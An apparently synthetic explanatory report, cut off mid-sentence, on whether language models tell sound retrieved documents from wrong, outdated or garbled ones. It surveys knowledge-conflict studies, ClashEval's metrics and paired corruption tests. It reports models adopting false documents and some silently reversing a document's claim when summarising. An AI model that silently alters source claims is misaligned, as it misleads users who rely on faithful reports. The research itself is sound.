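# Whether language models discern corrupted, outdated or badly formatted retrieved evidence

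## Retrieved documents and what a model already knows

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step fetches documents from a collection and places them in a language model's prompt before the model answers a question. Developers use it because the collection can be updated after the model's training ends. Some documents contain mistakes, some are out of date, and some are badly formatted, such as tables whose cells have been jumbled. Discernment here means relying on the sound documents and not on the defective ones, so a model fails if it either accepts everything in its prompt or ignores the prompt altogether.

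Suppose someone asks a postal service's assistant how much a stamp for an ordinary letter costs, and the price has risen from 80 to 90 cents since the model's training data ended.

Long before anyone asks a question, software gathers the collection (price lists, leaflets, press releases, help pages) and cuts it into passages. To index them, a smaller model called the encoder turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages on similar topics get similar vectors. When a question arrives, an encoder turns it into a vector too. The search compares this vector with the stored ones and keeps the k best matches, the "top-k" passages. The system puts these into the prompt along with the question, and the model writes its answer, ideally "90 cents".

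Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, introduced the name and this basic design. They cut the December 2018 Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and, in training, fetched 5 or 10 of them per question. The weight of a passage z for a question x came from the product of their vectors:

p(z | x) ∝ exp( d(z) · q(x) )

where d and q are the encoders for passages and questions. Their model read each passage separately with the question, and the system combined the resulting answers in proportion to these weights. Later systems usually merge the passages into one prompt. Either way the score measures how well a passage matches the question. Nothing in it checks whether the passage is true today, so last year's leaflet and this year's price list can score about the same.

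An answer can therefore come from the model's training, stored in its parameters, or from the context, meaning the retrieved text in the prompt. Lewis and colleagues called the first source parametric memory. In practice, a model can use both. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, their system correctly answered 11.8 percent of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. A model's prior answer is the one it gives with no document at all, such as 80 cents in the stamp example. Its closed-book accuracy is the share of questions it answers correctly that way.

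Researchers call a disagreement between these sources a knowledge conflict. The survey *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) sorts such conflicts into three kinds. In a context-memory conflict, the retrieved text contradicts what the model learned in training, as when the price list gives 90 cents but the model learned 80. In an inter-context conflict, two retrieved passages contradict each other, as the new price list and an old leaflet do. In an intra-memory conflict, the model's own knowledge is inconsistent. It answers 80 cents to one wording of the question and 75 to another because its training text contained several years' prices. Researchers have mostly studied context-memory conflicts. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026), which deals with intra-memory conflicts, counted only two notable earlier papers on them.

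Conflict with a model's memory is not a reliable sign that a document is bad. The correct price list conflicts with the model's memory, while the old leaflet agrees with it and leads to a wrong answer. Conflict also depends on the model, since a document that contradicts one model's memory may match another's. Xu and colleagues therefore advise testers to choose questions for each model that fit what it already has in memory.

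### How defects get in

A document collection can become unreliable even if nobody tampers with it. A clerk might type 9 cents instead of 90, or someone might upload a new price list and leave the old one online. A program that converts a PDF to text might lose the columns of a table and put a price beside the wrong item.

These accidents produce the three defects that matter here. A wrong document makes a claim that was never true. A stale document is genuine and was once correct, but its claim no longer holds at the time the question is about. A badly formatted document has a broken table, stray markup, scanning errors or similar damage, which doesn't always change its meaning, though it does in the postcard case.

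The retrieval pipeline can also damage text. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Oriented Information Retrieval*, trace unhelpful text to the collection, which contains duplicates and outdated pages; to the search, which returns near misses; and to the step that cuts and merges passages for the prompt. Cutting can remove the date or condition that limited a claim. If a leaflet has "valid until 31 March" at the top and prices a page below, the passage with the prices may reach the model without the date.

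Deliberate poisoning is a separate problem, in which someone plants text to change a system's answers and may tailor it to the search step or to the model. An ordinary typo is accidental, but it can appear in a source that readers have every reason to trust, such as an official price list.

Retrieved text can also be irrelevant without being wrong, like a page about parcel tracking retrieved for a question about letter stamps. A passage that is related to the question but points to a wrong answer, or to none, is usually called a distractor. Distractors lower accuracy even when every sentence in them is true. Dai and colleagues gave 500 Natural Questions items to Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small model from 2023. It answered 23.6 percent correctly with no documents and only 8.0 percent when every passage in the prompt was unhelpful. So a low score with retrieved text in the prompt can mean that the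 model relied on a false claim, or only that the extra text interfered with its answers.

### Memory or document: the early results

The first controlled tests suggested that models relied too little on the passages they were given. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took questions that a model answered correctly from a passage and replaced every occurrence of the answer in the passage with another name of the same type. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, but the model still answered Germany when asked whom the US fought in the First World War. A model trained on Natural Questions gave the original answer up to 20 percent of the time, and one trained on NewsQA, a set of questions about news stories, did so up to 75 percent of the time.

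Those were small models, mostly versions of Google's T5, which the researchers had fine-tuned on the question sets themselves. Much of what the models remembered came from that fine-tuning. When the model fine-tuned on Natural Questions gave either the old name or the new one, it gave the old one 29.5 percent of the time on its own training questions, but 1.5 percent of the time on questions whose answers had never come up in training.

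Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that swapping names in a passage leaves clues to the original answer. A passage that calls London the capital of the USA, for example, may still mention the Washington Monument. They instead asked eight models for an answer and an explanation, chose a false answer, and had ChatGPT write a fluent passage supporting it. They discarded cases where the passage failed to support the false answer or where the model changed its answer when shown its own explanation. The models tended to keep their remembered answers when names were swapped, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and PaLM 2, but mostly switched to the false answer when given fluent passages. Because both results came from the same set of questions about named people, places and works, this is the best direct evidence that how well a false document is made affects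 whether models accept it. However, the fluent passages also argued for their claims (one cited an official government website), so coherence may not be the only thing that changed.

GPT-4 switched to the false answer less often when one of the passages supported its memory. Xie and colleagues measured how often a model kept its remembered answer, out of all the times it chose either that or the false one. GPT-4 kept its remembered answer 8.9 percent of the time when given two fluent false passages and no supporting one. The figure rose to 65.4 percent with one false passage and one supporting passage, and was 50.3 percent with two false passages and one supporting passage. This is a problem for the stamp question, because an old leaflet retrieved alongside the current price list would support the model's outdated memory.

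The two teams also graded the same behaviour in opposite ways. Longpre and colleagues used the altered passage to represent a world that had changed, so a good model would follow it. Xie and colleagues considered a model that follows a false passage vulnerable to disinformation. Both readings are reasonable. The rate at which a model follows the document is not enough to decide between them, because it does not account for whether the model should have followed it.

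In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) kept only questions that a model had got wrong from memory, then showed it a genuine document with the right answer. The main models they tested repeated their old mistake in 0.1 to 6.2 percent of cases, depending on the model and the question set, but about a fifth of the time they gave a new wrong answer. Models were more likely to repeat the old mistake when it also appeared in the document, as it would if a model remembered a price as 80 cents and the document read "90 cents, up from 80".

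### An attempt to reconcile them

By then, findings differed on whether models rely more on retrieved text or on what they already know. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (Chen, Zhang and Choi, 2022) studied systems that read up to a hundred passages at once and found that the best-performing ones relied mostly on the retrieved text. *Conflicts in Texts*, a 2025 survey, called the field's findings "seemingly contradictory".

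Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that the contradiction is only apparent, because the experiments put models in three different situations. In the first, a model is given one document and nothing prompts it to recall its own answer, so the outcome depends on the document's quality, above all its coherence. In the second, the model's own answer and a contrary document are both present, and the outcome depends on how firmly training fixed the fact. In the third, the task determines which source should prevail. This idea builds on *Task Matters* (2025), which found that conflicts barely affect performance on tasks that need little knowledge but seriously harm it on tasks that need a lot. On this account, Longpre and Xie both studied the first situation, Longpre with incoherent documents and Xie with coherent ones.

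Jeripity Venkata tested this scheme with 9,970 calls to five models. The questions came from PopQA, the set of questions about named entities that Xie and colleagues had used. The "document" was always one sentence that stated a falsehood outright, such as naming the wrong person as a film's director. The table gives percentages; the last column is based on 100 questions, the others on about 450.

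| Model | Right with no document | Followed the false sentence, shown alone | Followed it after first giving its own answer | Followed it when told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 62.0 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.0 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2 | 97.6 | 96.0 | 11.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.1 | 84.7 | 72.5 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 39.6 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 70.8 |

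These numbers provide no evidence for the claim about coherence, which reconciles Longpre with Xie. Every false sentence had the same form, and Jeripity Venkata concedes that the experiment did not vary coherence. Most models already followed a bare assertion well over 90 percent of the time, so a better document could have raised the rate only slightly. The evidence for the coherence claim is still Xie and colleagues' own comparison.

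The results give more support to the claim about firmly fixed facts. After committing to an answer, GPT-5.5 switched to the false one for 94.6 percent of obscure subjects and 71.0 percent of well-known ones. Three of the other four models showed a similar drop, while Gemini's rate was nearly flat. But the prompt in this condition also announced that a new source disagreed, and the single-document prompt did not. The drop between the two middle columns could come from that warning as much as from the model's earlier answer. The first column also shows that these models knew only 40 to 62 percent of the answers to begin with, so much of the switching replaced one wrong answer with another.

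Instructions had by far the largest effect. Every model almost always followed the document when told to use only that, and the three closed commercial models almost never followed it when told to use their own knowledge. Models can therefore set a document aside on request, but the request also warned that the document might contain errors, so the models did not have to detect any problem themselves.

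The paper's account of older studies also needs care. It says that 47 percent of answers stayed with memory in Longpre and colleagues' study, and contrasts this with 96 percent following the document in Xie and colleagues' study. But Longpre and colleagues' main results were the 20 and 75 percent given above, and the 96 percent fits ChatGPT better than it fits the other models Xie and colleagues tested. Another of the four contradictions the paper sets out to resolve is between Xie and colleagues and "Augenstein et al.", but the reference entry for "Augenstein et al." leads to Xie and colleagues' paper.

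In September 2026, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller published outside evidence on coherence in *Memory vs. Context?*, which tested 31 open models with at most 32 billion parameters. Replacing a one-sentence false claim with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens (word fragments) made every model more likely to give the false answer, by a median of 19 percentage points. The direction of the effect therefore looks solid. It is much less clear that coherence is the dominant factor, because changing only the wording of the question shifted one model's reliance on memory by as much as 95 points. In some older models, placing a paragraph about plant cells between the false claim and the question was about as effective as a coherent argument at producing the false answer. A scheme with one dominant factor per situation is probably too simple to explain these results.

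Current models still tend to favour the document over what they already know. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) first checked that five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, reliably knew the relevant facts, then gave them a document arguing for a wrong answer. They had a language model write documents for health, economics and psychology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of advanced knowledge, and also used Xie and colleagues' data. The models adopted the document's answer in most cases on every question set except FaithEval, whose claims are openly absurd. Of the five models, GPT and Claude most often kept to what they knew. Only about a third of all responses mentioned the conflict.

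## What counts as telling good evidence from bad

The postal assistant should follow a correct price list and answer 90 cents, but it should not rely on one where a clerk has mistyped the price as 9. A test of discernment therefore needs both kinds of document, and every answer then falls into one of four cells:

| | Model relies on the document | Model does not rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound document** | Correct use | Missed evidence |
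| **Defective document** | Accepted error | Correct rejection |

The use rate is the share of sound documents that the model relied on. The rejection rate is the share of defective documents that it did not rely on. A model that ignores every document has a perfect rejection rate and a use rate of zero, and a model that relies on every document has the reverse. Neither model can tell a good document from a bad one, but each would score perfectly on a test that contained only one row of the table.

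Averaging the two rates gives both of these models 50 percent. If all the answers are pooled into one score, the result depends on the share of documents that are defective. When nine in ten are defective, a model that ignores every document scores 90 percent.

A stricter approach is to score documents in pairs. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) defines faithfulness over two texts that differ only in whether they contain the information needed to answer a question. A faithful model answers when the information is there and abstains when it is missing. A model that always answers or always abstains fails every pair.

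Whether a document is sound or defective depends on the question. One question in *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026), for example, is about California's minimum wage at the start of 2015. One text correctly gave the 2016 wage, and another falsely gave the 2016 figure as the wage for 2015. Both texts point to the same wrong answer, but only the second contains a false statement. On questions they had answered correctly without a text, six open models switched to the wrong answer 29.3 percent of the time after reading a true statement about the wrong year, place or entity, and 75.4 percent of the time after reading a false one.

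Testers also have to infer from the answer whether a model relied on the document. If the model's training and an old leaflet both give 80 cents, the answer "80 cents" could have come from either. Most tests therefore first record the model's answer without the document, then concentrate on questions where the document contradicts that answer.

### Four responses, one score

A model that does not follow a false document may still give a wrong answer. Shown the 9-cent price list, the assistant might answer 9 cents, answer 90 from its own knowledge or another passage, abstain, or give some other answer, such as 75. Under plain accuracy, every response except 90 is a failure, although a customer who learns that the list looks unreliable is better off than one who puts 9 cents on a letter. Counting only how often a model repeats the false claim is too lenient, because an answer of 75 cents is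 then scored as resisting the false document.

Wrong answers that don't repeat the misleading passage's claim can be very common. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) reports on three small models that gave 2,350 answers, excluding abstentions, after reading a misleading passage. The models repeated the planted claim in 59.6 percent of these answers, gave another wrong answer in 36.2 percent and were correct in 4.3 percent. Counting only repeated claims as failures would suggest that the models resisted the misleading passage about 40 percent of the time.

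*When Context Misleads* (Jin, Yang and Chen, 2026) used the same kind of breakdown for five larger open models. The prompt warned that the text might be misleading and asked for the true answer. Even so, 57.9 percent of the answers followed the false text, 25.8 percent were correct, and the rest were refusals or unrelated answers.

A single score can also hide the effects of an instruction. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) pairs each of 1,827 questions about events between 2020 and early 2024 with a true and a false news-style passage. The baseline prompt let models use both the passage and their own knowledge. A second prompt, called Verify, told them to check the passage's reliability and then either answer from it or abstain. With Verify, GPT-5.1's adoption of false answers rose from 42.7 to 74.8 percent, and its accuracy with true passages fell from 92.3 to 62.5 percent. Almost all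 the lost correct answers became abstentions. On 186 questions, it accepted the false passage and declined to answer from the true one.

This is partly due to the wording of the Verify instruction, which gave the passage priority over the model's own knowledge. A model that followed it could no longer override a false passage, so the result does not show that checking documents is harmful in itself.

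Instructions can also reduce errors mainly by making a model answer less often. Wang and colleagues told models to use only text that applied to the question and otherwise to abstain. This roughly halved the errors caused by true statements about the wrong year, place or entity, mostly because the models abstained far more. Accuracy fell even when the correct text was present. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the rates of correct answers, misled answers and abstentions together.

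### ClashEval

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) built *ClashEval* around both rows of the table. They noted that if a test contained only wrong documents, a model could do very well by ignoring every document.

The paper uses pages on six subjects: drug doses from UpToDate, a reference site for clinicians; news from the Associated Press; and Olympic records, years, names and places from Wikipedia. GPT-4o used the pages to produce questions, their answers and the excerpts containing those answers. The paper reports 1,294 questions in total, but its counts for the six subjects add up to 1,278.

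The researchers then changed the answer inside each document by a known amount. For doses, sports records and figures in the news, they multiplied the original value by each of ten factors between 0.1 and 10. They moved years by up to a century in either direction. For names and places, they wrote a slight, a significant and a comical variant. Bob Green, for example, became Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle and Blob Lawnface.

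Each model answered every question with no document and again with one. Wu and colleagues defined three measures. Let D mean that the document is correct, P that the prior answer is correct, and A that the model's answer with the document is correct. Then:

accuracy = Pr( A | D or P )

context bias = Pr( not A | P but not D )

prior bias = Pr( not A | D but not P )

The vertical bar means "given that". Context bias, for example, covers only cases where the document was wrong and the model's prior answer was right. All three measures leave out cases where both were wrong, since neither source could have led to the right answer.

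One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, for treating agitation. The original document gave 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg when it had no document. Its answers to the altered documents depended on the size of the change:

| Change to the document | Dose in the document (mg) | GPT-4o's answer (mg) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 times | 3 | 20 |
| 0.4 times | 12 | 20 |
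| None | 30 | 30 |
| 1.5 times | 45 | 45 |
| 10 times | 300 | 20 |

GPT-4o accepted the correct dose and one 50% higher, but returned to its prior answer of 20 mg when the document's figure was very low or very high. This illustrates graded plausibility well. It is not an example of context bias, because the prior answer was also wrong. GPT-4o rejected three false doses but gave a wrong answer each time.

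The size of a change is only a rough guide to how implausible the new value looks, and it depends on the starting value being right. Another published example gives the Olympic record for 10,000-metre speed skating as 49.45 seconds, which would require an average speed of over 700 km/h. The version labelled "10 times" gives just over eight minutes and is the least implausible of the five.

#### What it found

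Wu and colleagues tested six models that are now outdated, including GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and the Claude Opus of early 2024, but two patterns they found are of more lasting interest. Models were less likely to adopt a document's value the further it was from the original value, and the more confident they were in their prior answer. For every 10-point rise in confidence, measured as the probability the model gave to the words of its prior answer, adoption fell by between 1 and 4.5 percentage points, depending on the subject.

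The paper gives two sets of figures for the biases. Its text puts Claude Opus's context bias at 15.7 percent and its prior bias at 2.1 percent. Its table of choices gives 31.3 and 4.2 percent, twice as much, and the other models' figures also differ by a factor of two. Dividing the errors of one kind by all the cases of both kinds, with the two kinds weighted equally, gives the smaller figures. But context bias is defined only for cases where the document was wrong and the prior answer right, so only those cases belong in the denominator, and the table's 31.3 percent fits the definition. The paper's main finding, that models gave up correct knowledge over 60 percent of the time, also uses the table's measure, which is 60.8 percent for GPT-4o.

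A smaller mismatch is that the formula for context bias, read literally, counts every wrong answer, including those that match neither the document nor the prior answer. Claude Opus gave such answers in 10.2 percent of these cases, and counting them would raise its context bias to 41.5 percent. Wu and colleagues describe the measure as the probability that a model uses the document, so they evidently meant to count only the wrong answers that match the document.

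They also tried a simple remedy. For each question, they compared the model's confidence with and without the document, after putting both on a common scale, and kept the more confident answer. This cut GPT-4o's context bias from 60.8 to about 21 percent but raised its prior bias from about 4 to 17 percent. (These bias rates are conditional and are twice the paper's figures.) Overall accuracy rose from 61.5 to 75.4 percent. The remedy helped on this test, but the drop in context bias alone overstates the benefit.

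#### Newer models

More recent models still accept many false documents. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) let models search the web and altered the answers in the search results. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 each adopted about half of the plausible false answers. On questions they had answered correctly without searching, they still adopted 33 to 40 percent. Yang and colleagues call this figure the "override rate" because the document overrides the model. This report uses "override" in the opposite sense, to mean that the model overrides the document.

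Their main experiment, with 14 other models, complicates the first ClashEval pattern. The models adopted 68.0 percent of plausible errors, such as the name of a former German chancellor in place of the current one. They adopted 36.9 percent of invented names and implausible numbers, but only 12.6 percent of answers taken from unrelated questions, such as "11" for the chancellor's name. The models apparently found it much easier to reject an answer of the wrong type than an invented one of the right type, so distance from the truth is only part of what makes a false value implausible.

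### Separating discernment from trust

A model may accept fewer false documents because it is better at spotting them, or because it trusts all documents less. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, separates these two explanations. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a different decision, whether a model should use a tool. In one test, two small models had almost the same accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, but one rarely used the tool even when it should have, and the other used it most of the time, often needlessly.

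For documents, let H be the share of correct documents that a model follows, and F the share of wrong documents that it follows. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [ z(H) + z(F) ]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. The sensitivity, d′ (read "d-prime"), is zero if a model follows correct and wrong documents equally often, and grows as the two rates move apart. The criterion, c, measures the model's general reluctance to follow documents, so a negative value means it follows them readily.

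In ClashEval, Claude Opus followed correct documents 90.1 percent of the time and wrong ones 31.3 percent of the time. The values of z are 1.287 and −0.487, so d′ is about 1.77. The same calculation for all six models gives:

| Model | Followed correct documents (%) | Followed wrong documents (%) | Accuracy (%) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 90.1 | 31.3 | 74.3 | 1.77 | −0.40 |
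| Claude Sonnet | 88.1 | 40.1 | 65.8 | 1.43 | −0.46 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 86.0 | 49.0 | 62.4 | 1.11 | −0.53 |
| GPT-4o | 90.3 | 60.8 | 61.5 | 1.02 | −0.79 |
| GPT-3.5 | 84.1 | 62.6 | 53.9 | 0.68 | −0.66 |
| Llama-3 | 79.3 | 52.9 | 50.0 | 0.74 | −0.44 |

GPT-4o and Claude Opus used correct documents almost equally well, so a test with only correct documents would have rated them about the same. But GPT-4o was less discerning and more trusting than Claude Opus. Llama-3's accuracy was 50 percent, which a model could get by always following the documents, yet its d′ was well above zero and slightly higher than GPT-3.5's. Its accuracy was low partly because it often gave an answer that matched neither source.

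These d′ values need caution because the two rates come from different questions. The rate for correct documents covers questions the model had got wrong from memory, while the rate for wrong documents covers questions it had got right. GPT-4o knew only 8.8 percent of the news answers, so about 217 of the 238 news questions could count towards the first rate and only about 21 towards the second. A model could even get a reasonably good d′ without judging the documents at all, by keeping its high-confidence answers and adopting the document's answer otherwise. The link between confidence and adoption suggests that this happened to some extent.

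FutureBench avoids the problem because it pairs true and false passages with the same questions. Under the baseline prompt, GPT-5.1 gave the passage's answer 92.3 percent of the time when the passage was true and 42.7 percent when it was false, for a d′ of about 1.6. Under Verify, d′ falls to about −0.35, which means the model gave the passage's answer more often when the passage was false. Some of the correct answers may have come from memory, so even these figures don't isolate how the model judged the passages.

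Scores also depend on the mix of documents in the test. ClashEval's wrong documents range from slightly wrong to absurd, and adding more absurd ones would probably raise every model's d′. Dong and colleagues warn that a criterion calculated in this way depends on a test's mix of examples and cannot be compared with one from another test. A test also cannot show which criterion is best, because that depends on how much harm each kind of error does and how common defects are in practice.

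Wu and colleagues also added four similar documents to the prompt. GPT-4o then followed wrong documents much less often, and its d′ rose from 1.09 to 1.41. Claude Opus's d′ fell from 1.85 to 1.48, mainly because it followed correct documents 77.8 percent of the time, down from 90.1 percent. (The single-document rates here differ slightly from those in the table.) With only two models, it is hard to say whether extra documents usually help.

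### Rejecting sound evidence

In most of these tests, models accepted too much. Al Mamun, Islam and Ameen (2026), in *Beyond QASecClaw*, found the opposite in software assurance, which establishes that a program does what it should. They gave a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, reports from a tool that searches Java programs for inputs that cause a failure. The model had to decide whether each report was acceptable evidence about the program.

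Each of the 20 programs in a set came with one sound report and five corrupted ones. In one program, a function returned nothing when its input was 0, which crashed the next step. The sound report covered all inputs from 0 to 15 and recorded the crash. A corrupted report left out input 0 and marked the program as passed. Other corrupted reports, for example, covered an old version of the program or omitted a required check.

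The model accepted only 0 to 3 percent of the corrupted reports, depending on the set-up, but this doesn't show that it could tell good reports from bad, because it also rejected 70 to 100 percent of the sound ones. Rejecting every report would have been right for 100 of the 120 in each set, or 83 percent.

The model's explanations suggest that it went wrong by judging the program instead of the report, an error Al Mamun and colleagues call "applicability confusion". In the responses they inspected, it rejected an accurate report of a crash because the program was unsafe. A simple checker that compared each report's stated scope with the task classified every report correctly, although the researchers had built the corruptions so that such mismatches were easy to find.

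The experiment tested one small model, and Al Mamun and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in the design: every sound report described a failure, and every corrupted one described a success. The model may therefore have been reacting to bad news about the program, and might have accepted a sound report of success. The experiment still shows that a rejection rate can be misleading on its own.

### Faithful to the text or to the facts

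All of this assumes that a model should give the true answer. Some researchers think it should instead be faithful to the text it is given, even if that text is wrong.

The case for faithfulness is strongest when the user wants to know what the text says. If a tenant asks for a summary of a lease that requires three days' notice, and the model writes "thirty days" because that is more usual, the summary is wrong about the clause the tenant most needed to see. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that clinical notes should record the symptoms a patient reports even if they conflict with medical knowledge.

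Models summarised 940 pairs of documents. The documents in each pair were identical except that one made a claim the models agreed with and the other made a conflicting claim. A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim as written, with or without a separate disclaimer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 faithfully summarised about 99 percent of the documents it agreed with, but only 66.7 percent of the others. Some failures were easier for a reader to detect than others. On safety-related topics, Claude mostly refused, which a reader can see. A 70-billion-parameter version of the open model Tulu 3 reversed the document's claim without warning in 46.9 percent of cases.

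The problem may be smaller with ordinary facts. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) had models write text from data about Czech and Slovak subjects, some of it deliberately false. Faithfulness to the data was only 0.05 points lower on a five-point scale when the data was false. This result is compatible with those of Zahraei and colleagues, because models may know little about such local facts, and Zahraei and colleagues found hardly any gap on topics where models had no confident belief.

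The case for judging answers by their truth is strongest when the text is only a means to an answer. A nurse who asks for the maximum dose of olanzapine wants to know what is safe to give. If the retrieved page misprints the dose, a model that repeats it is faithful to the page but may harm the patient. Yet the counterfactual part of FaithEval, which uses absurd claims, gives credit for following the supplied text. The same behaviour would count as an error on FutureBench, because Lai and Huang always score against the facts. Under the definition in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, even a true answer counts against a model if the text did not contain enough information to support it.

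Much of this dispute disappears once the question is precise. The lease is sound evidence for "What notice period does this lease set?", even if the period is unusual, but it may be poor evidence for "How much notice do I have to give?", since the law may require something else. The hard cases are those where the user does not make clear which question they mean.

Jin and colleagues treat success as dependent on the user's intent, and they scored the same questions and texts under two instructions. Without any text, the open model Qwen3-32B correctly answered 84.6 percent of the questions in CounterFact, a set of simple facts paired with false statements. When told to answer strictly from the text, it did so 99.0 percent of the time, giving the false answer. When told that the text might mislead and that it should give the true answer, it was right only 10.0 percent of the time.

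*Task Matters* gives the best evidence that the right response to a conflict depends on the task. It tested the same conflicts in five tasks, from copying out a sentence to combining the passage with the model's own knowledge. When GPT-5.2 had to answer only from its own knowledge, it scored 89.2 percent with a passage that agreed with that knowledge, 71.8 percent with an implausible contradictory passage and 33.7 percent with a plausible one. So implausibility helped the model ignore the text. But when GPT-5.2 had to answer only from the passage, it scored about 31 points lower with the implausible passage than with the one that agreed with its knowledge. Sensitivity to implausible claims, which ClashEval rewards, causes errors in that task.

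The drop to 33.7 percent contrasts with Jeripity Venkata's test, in which commercial models told to use their own knowledge almost never followed a false sentence. The difference may come from the test designs. Jeripity Venkata's test used a single bare sentence and warned of possible errors, while *Task Matters* used fuller, plausible passages from question sets in which more than one answer has support. *Task Matters* also counted the model's own prior answer as "correct" in this experiment, so the score measures how well the model kept to that answer, not whether the answer was true.

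The disagreement can affect grading too. In *Task Matters*, GPT-4o graded answers by whether they matched a reference answer. For a question about whether a toothache can be treated at home, the reference answer was "yes". GPT-4o rejected a matching answer because the answer repeated the passage's dangerous advice to use sandpaper and motor oil. On 50 examples, GPT-4o's chance-corrected agreement with a human grader was 0.79, compared with 0.90 between two humans.

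A model can often satisfy both sides by reporting what the document says and adding that it appears to be wrong. Luo and colleagues found that only about a third of responses mentioned a conflict, and they argue that tests should score this disclosure separately from the choice of answer. In their multiple-choice test, every model was more likely to keep its correct answer when it also mentioned the conflict. In realistic writing tasks, such as drafting an official leaflet from a document with a false claim, Claude Sonnet 5 refused high-stakes tasks more often than the other models, while GPT-5.4 usually did the task and was the most likely to correct the claim.

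## How tests build controlled corruptions

A tester can check how a wrong price affects the postal assistant by asking the same question twice, once with the correct price list in the prompt and once with a copy that gives 9 cents instead of 90. The instructions, the other passages, the model and its settings stay the same. If the assistant is right the first time and wrong the second, the altered price is the likely cause. This is called a paired design, and the known change is called a controlled corruption.

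Pairing also ensures that neither side ends up with the harder questions, as could happen in ClashEval.

An edit may change more than the tester intended, though. If a language model rewrites a leaflet to insert a false price, it may also change the leaflet's tone or length, and the assistant might react to that. Some testers therefore add a placebo edit, which alters the text but leaves the facts intact. *Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains* (2026) used one to isolate the effect of removing the answer from a passage. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), which tests how well models judge research proposals, calls it a sham edit and subtracts its effect:

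adjusted preference = Pr( judge prefers the original | real defect ) − Pr( judge prefers the original | sham edit )

A judge that dislikes every rewritten proposal gets zero, however often it rejects the defective ones.

Chance can also make two answers differ, because most systems choose words partly at random. Testers can check for this by counting how many answers changed from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right. Chance alone would make the two counts about equal, so a large imbalance suggests that the corruption had an effect.

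### What the question alone can reveal

Some systems estimate from the question alone how reliable an answer will be, for example to send difficult questions to a larger model. Basavaraj and Kumar (2026) proved in *TRIAGE* that no such estimate can detect corrupted evidence in a paired test.

The proof uses a measure called AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Suppose a detector gives every item a score, and a higher score means that the evidence is more likely to be corrupted. For each possible cut-off, the curve plots the share of corrupted items above it against the share of clean items above it. The area under the curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen corrupted item scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half:

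AUROC = Pr( S⁺ > S⁻ ) + ½ Pr( S⁺ = S⁻ )

Here S⁺ is the score of the corrupted item and S⁻ is the score of the clean one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives ½.

In a paired test, each question appears once with clean evidence and once with corrupted evidence. A score that depends only on the question is the same both times, so the corrupted items and the clean items have identical lists of scores. Picking one item from each group amounts to picking twice from the same list, and either pick is equally likely to be the higher:

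Pr( S⁺ > S⁻ ) = Pr( S⁻ > S⁺ )

These two probabilities and the probability of a tie add to 1. Therefore 2 Pr( S⁺ > S⁻ ) + Pr( S⁺ = S⁻ ) = 1, and halving both sides gives an AUROC of ½.

For example, if two questions score 0.3 and 0.7, there are four ways to pair a corrupted item with a clean one. The corrupted item scores higher in one pair, lower in another and is tied in the other two, which gives (1 + ½ + ½) / 4 = ½.

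In ClashEval, a model could do fairly well by following the document only when its confidence in its own answer was low. By the same reasoning, this strategy would not work in a paired test, because that confidence depends only on the question, so the model would follow clean and corrupted documents equally often.

Basavaraj and Kumar also measured what a detector gains by reading the evidence. They used RGB, a set of questions with passages that do or don't contain the answer, and confirmed that the questions in all 400 pairs were identical. Their corruption swapped useful passages for related ones without the answer, so the task was to detect missing evidence rather than false claims. When all the useful passages were gone, a combined detector that included a score based on shared vocabulary did little better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.571. They had predicted at least 0.70. They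 then tested a commercial judge model that read the passages and assessed whether they could answer the question. Its AUROC was 0.846, and 0.926 on 100 further questions, but only 0.573 and 0.667 when half the useful passages remained.

The small model's uncertainty about its answers had an AUROC of 0.504. Basavaraj and Kumar attribute this to the fluency of the swapped passages, but they also disclose that the model answered without seeing the passages unless a later checking step ran. Their proof implies a value close to 0.5 in that case, so the result cannot show whether a model becomes less certain after reading bad evidence.

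### A clean row that was not clean

A test that corrupts evidence to varying degrees also needs a condition in which nothing is corrupted. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) reports that an earlier version of the study lacked one.

The study is about tampering, but its edits resemble ordinary mistakes: a swapped name, a changed number or an inserted "never". A small Llama model with 8 billion parameters read three passages per question, and a program corrupted a chosen share p of them. It calculated the number of passages to corrupt as

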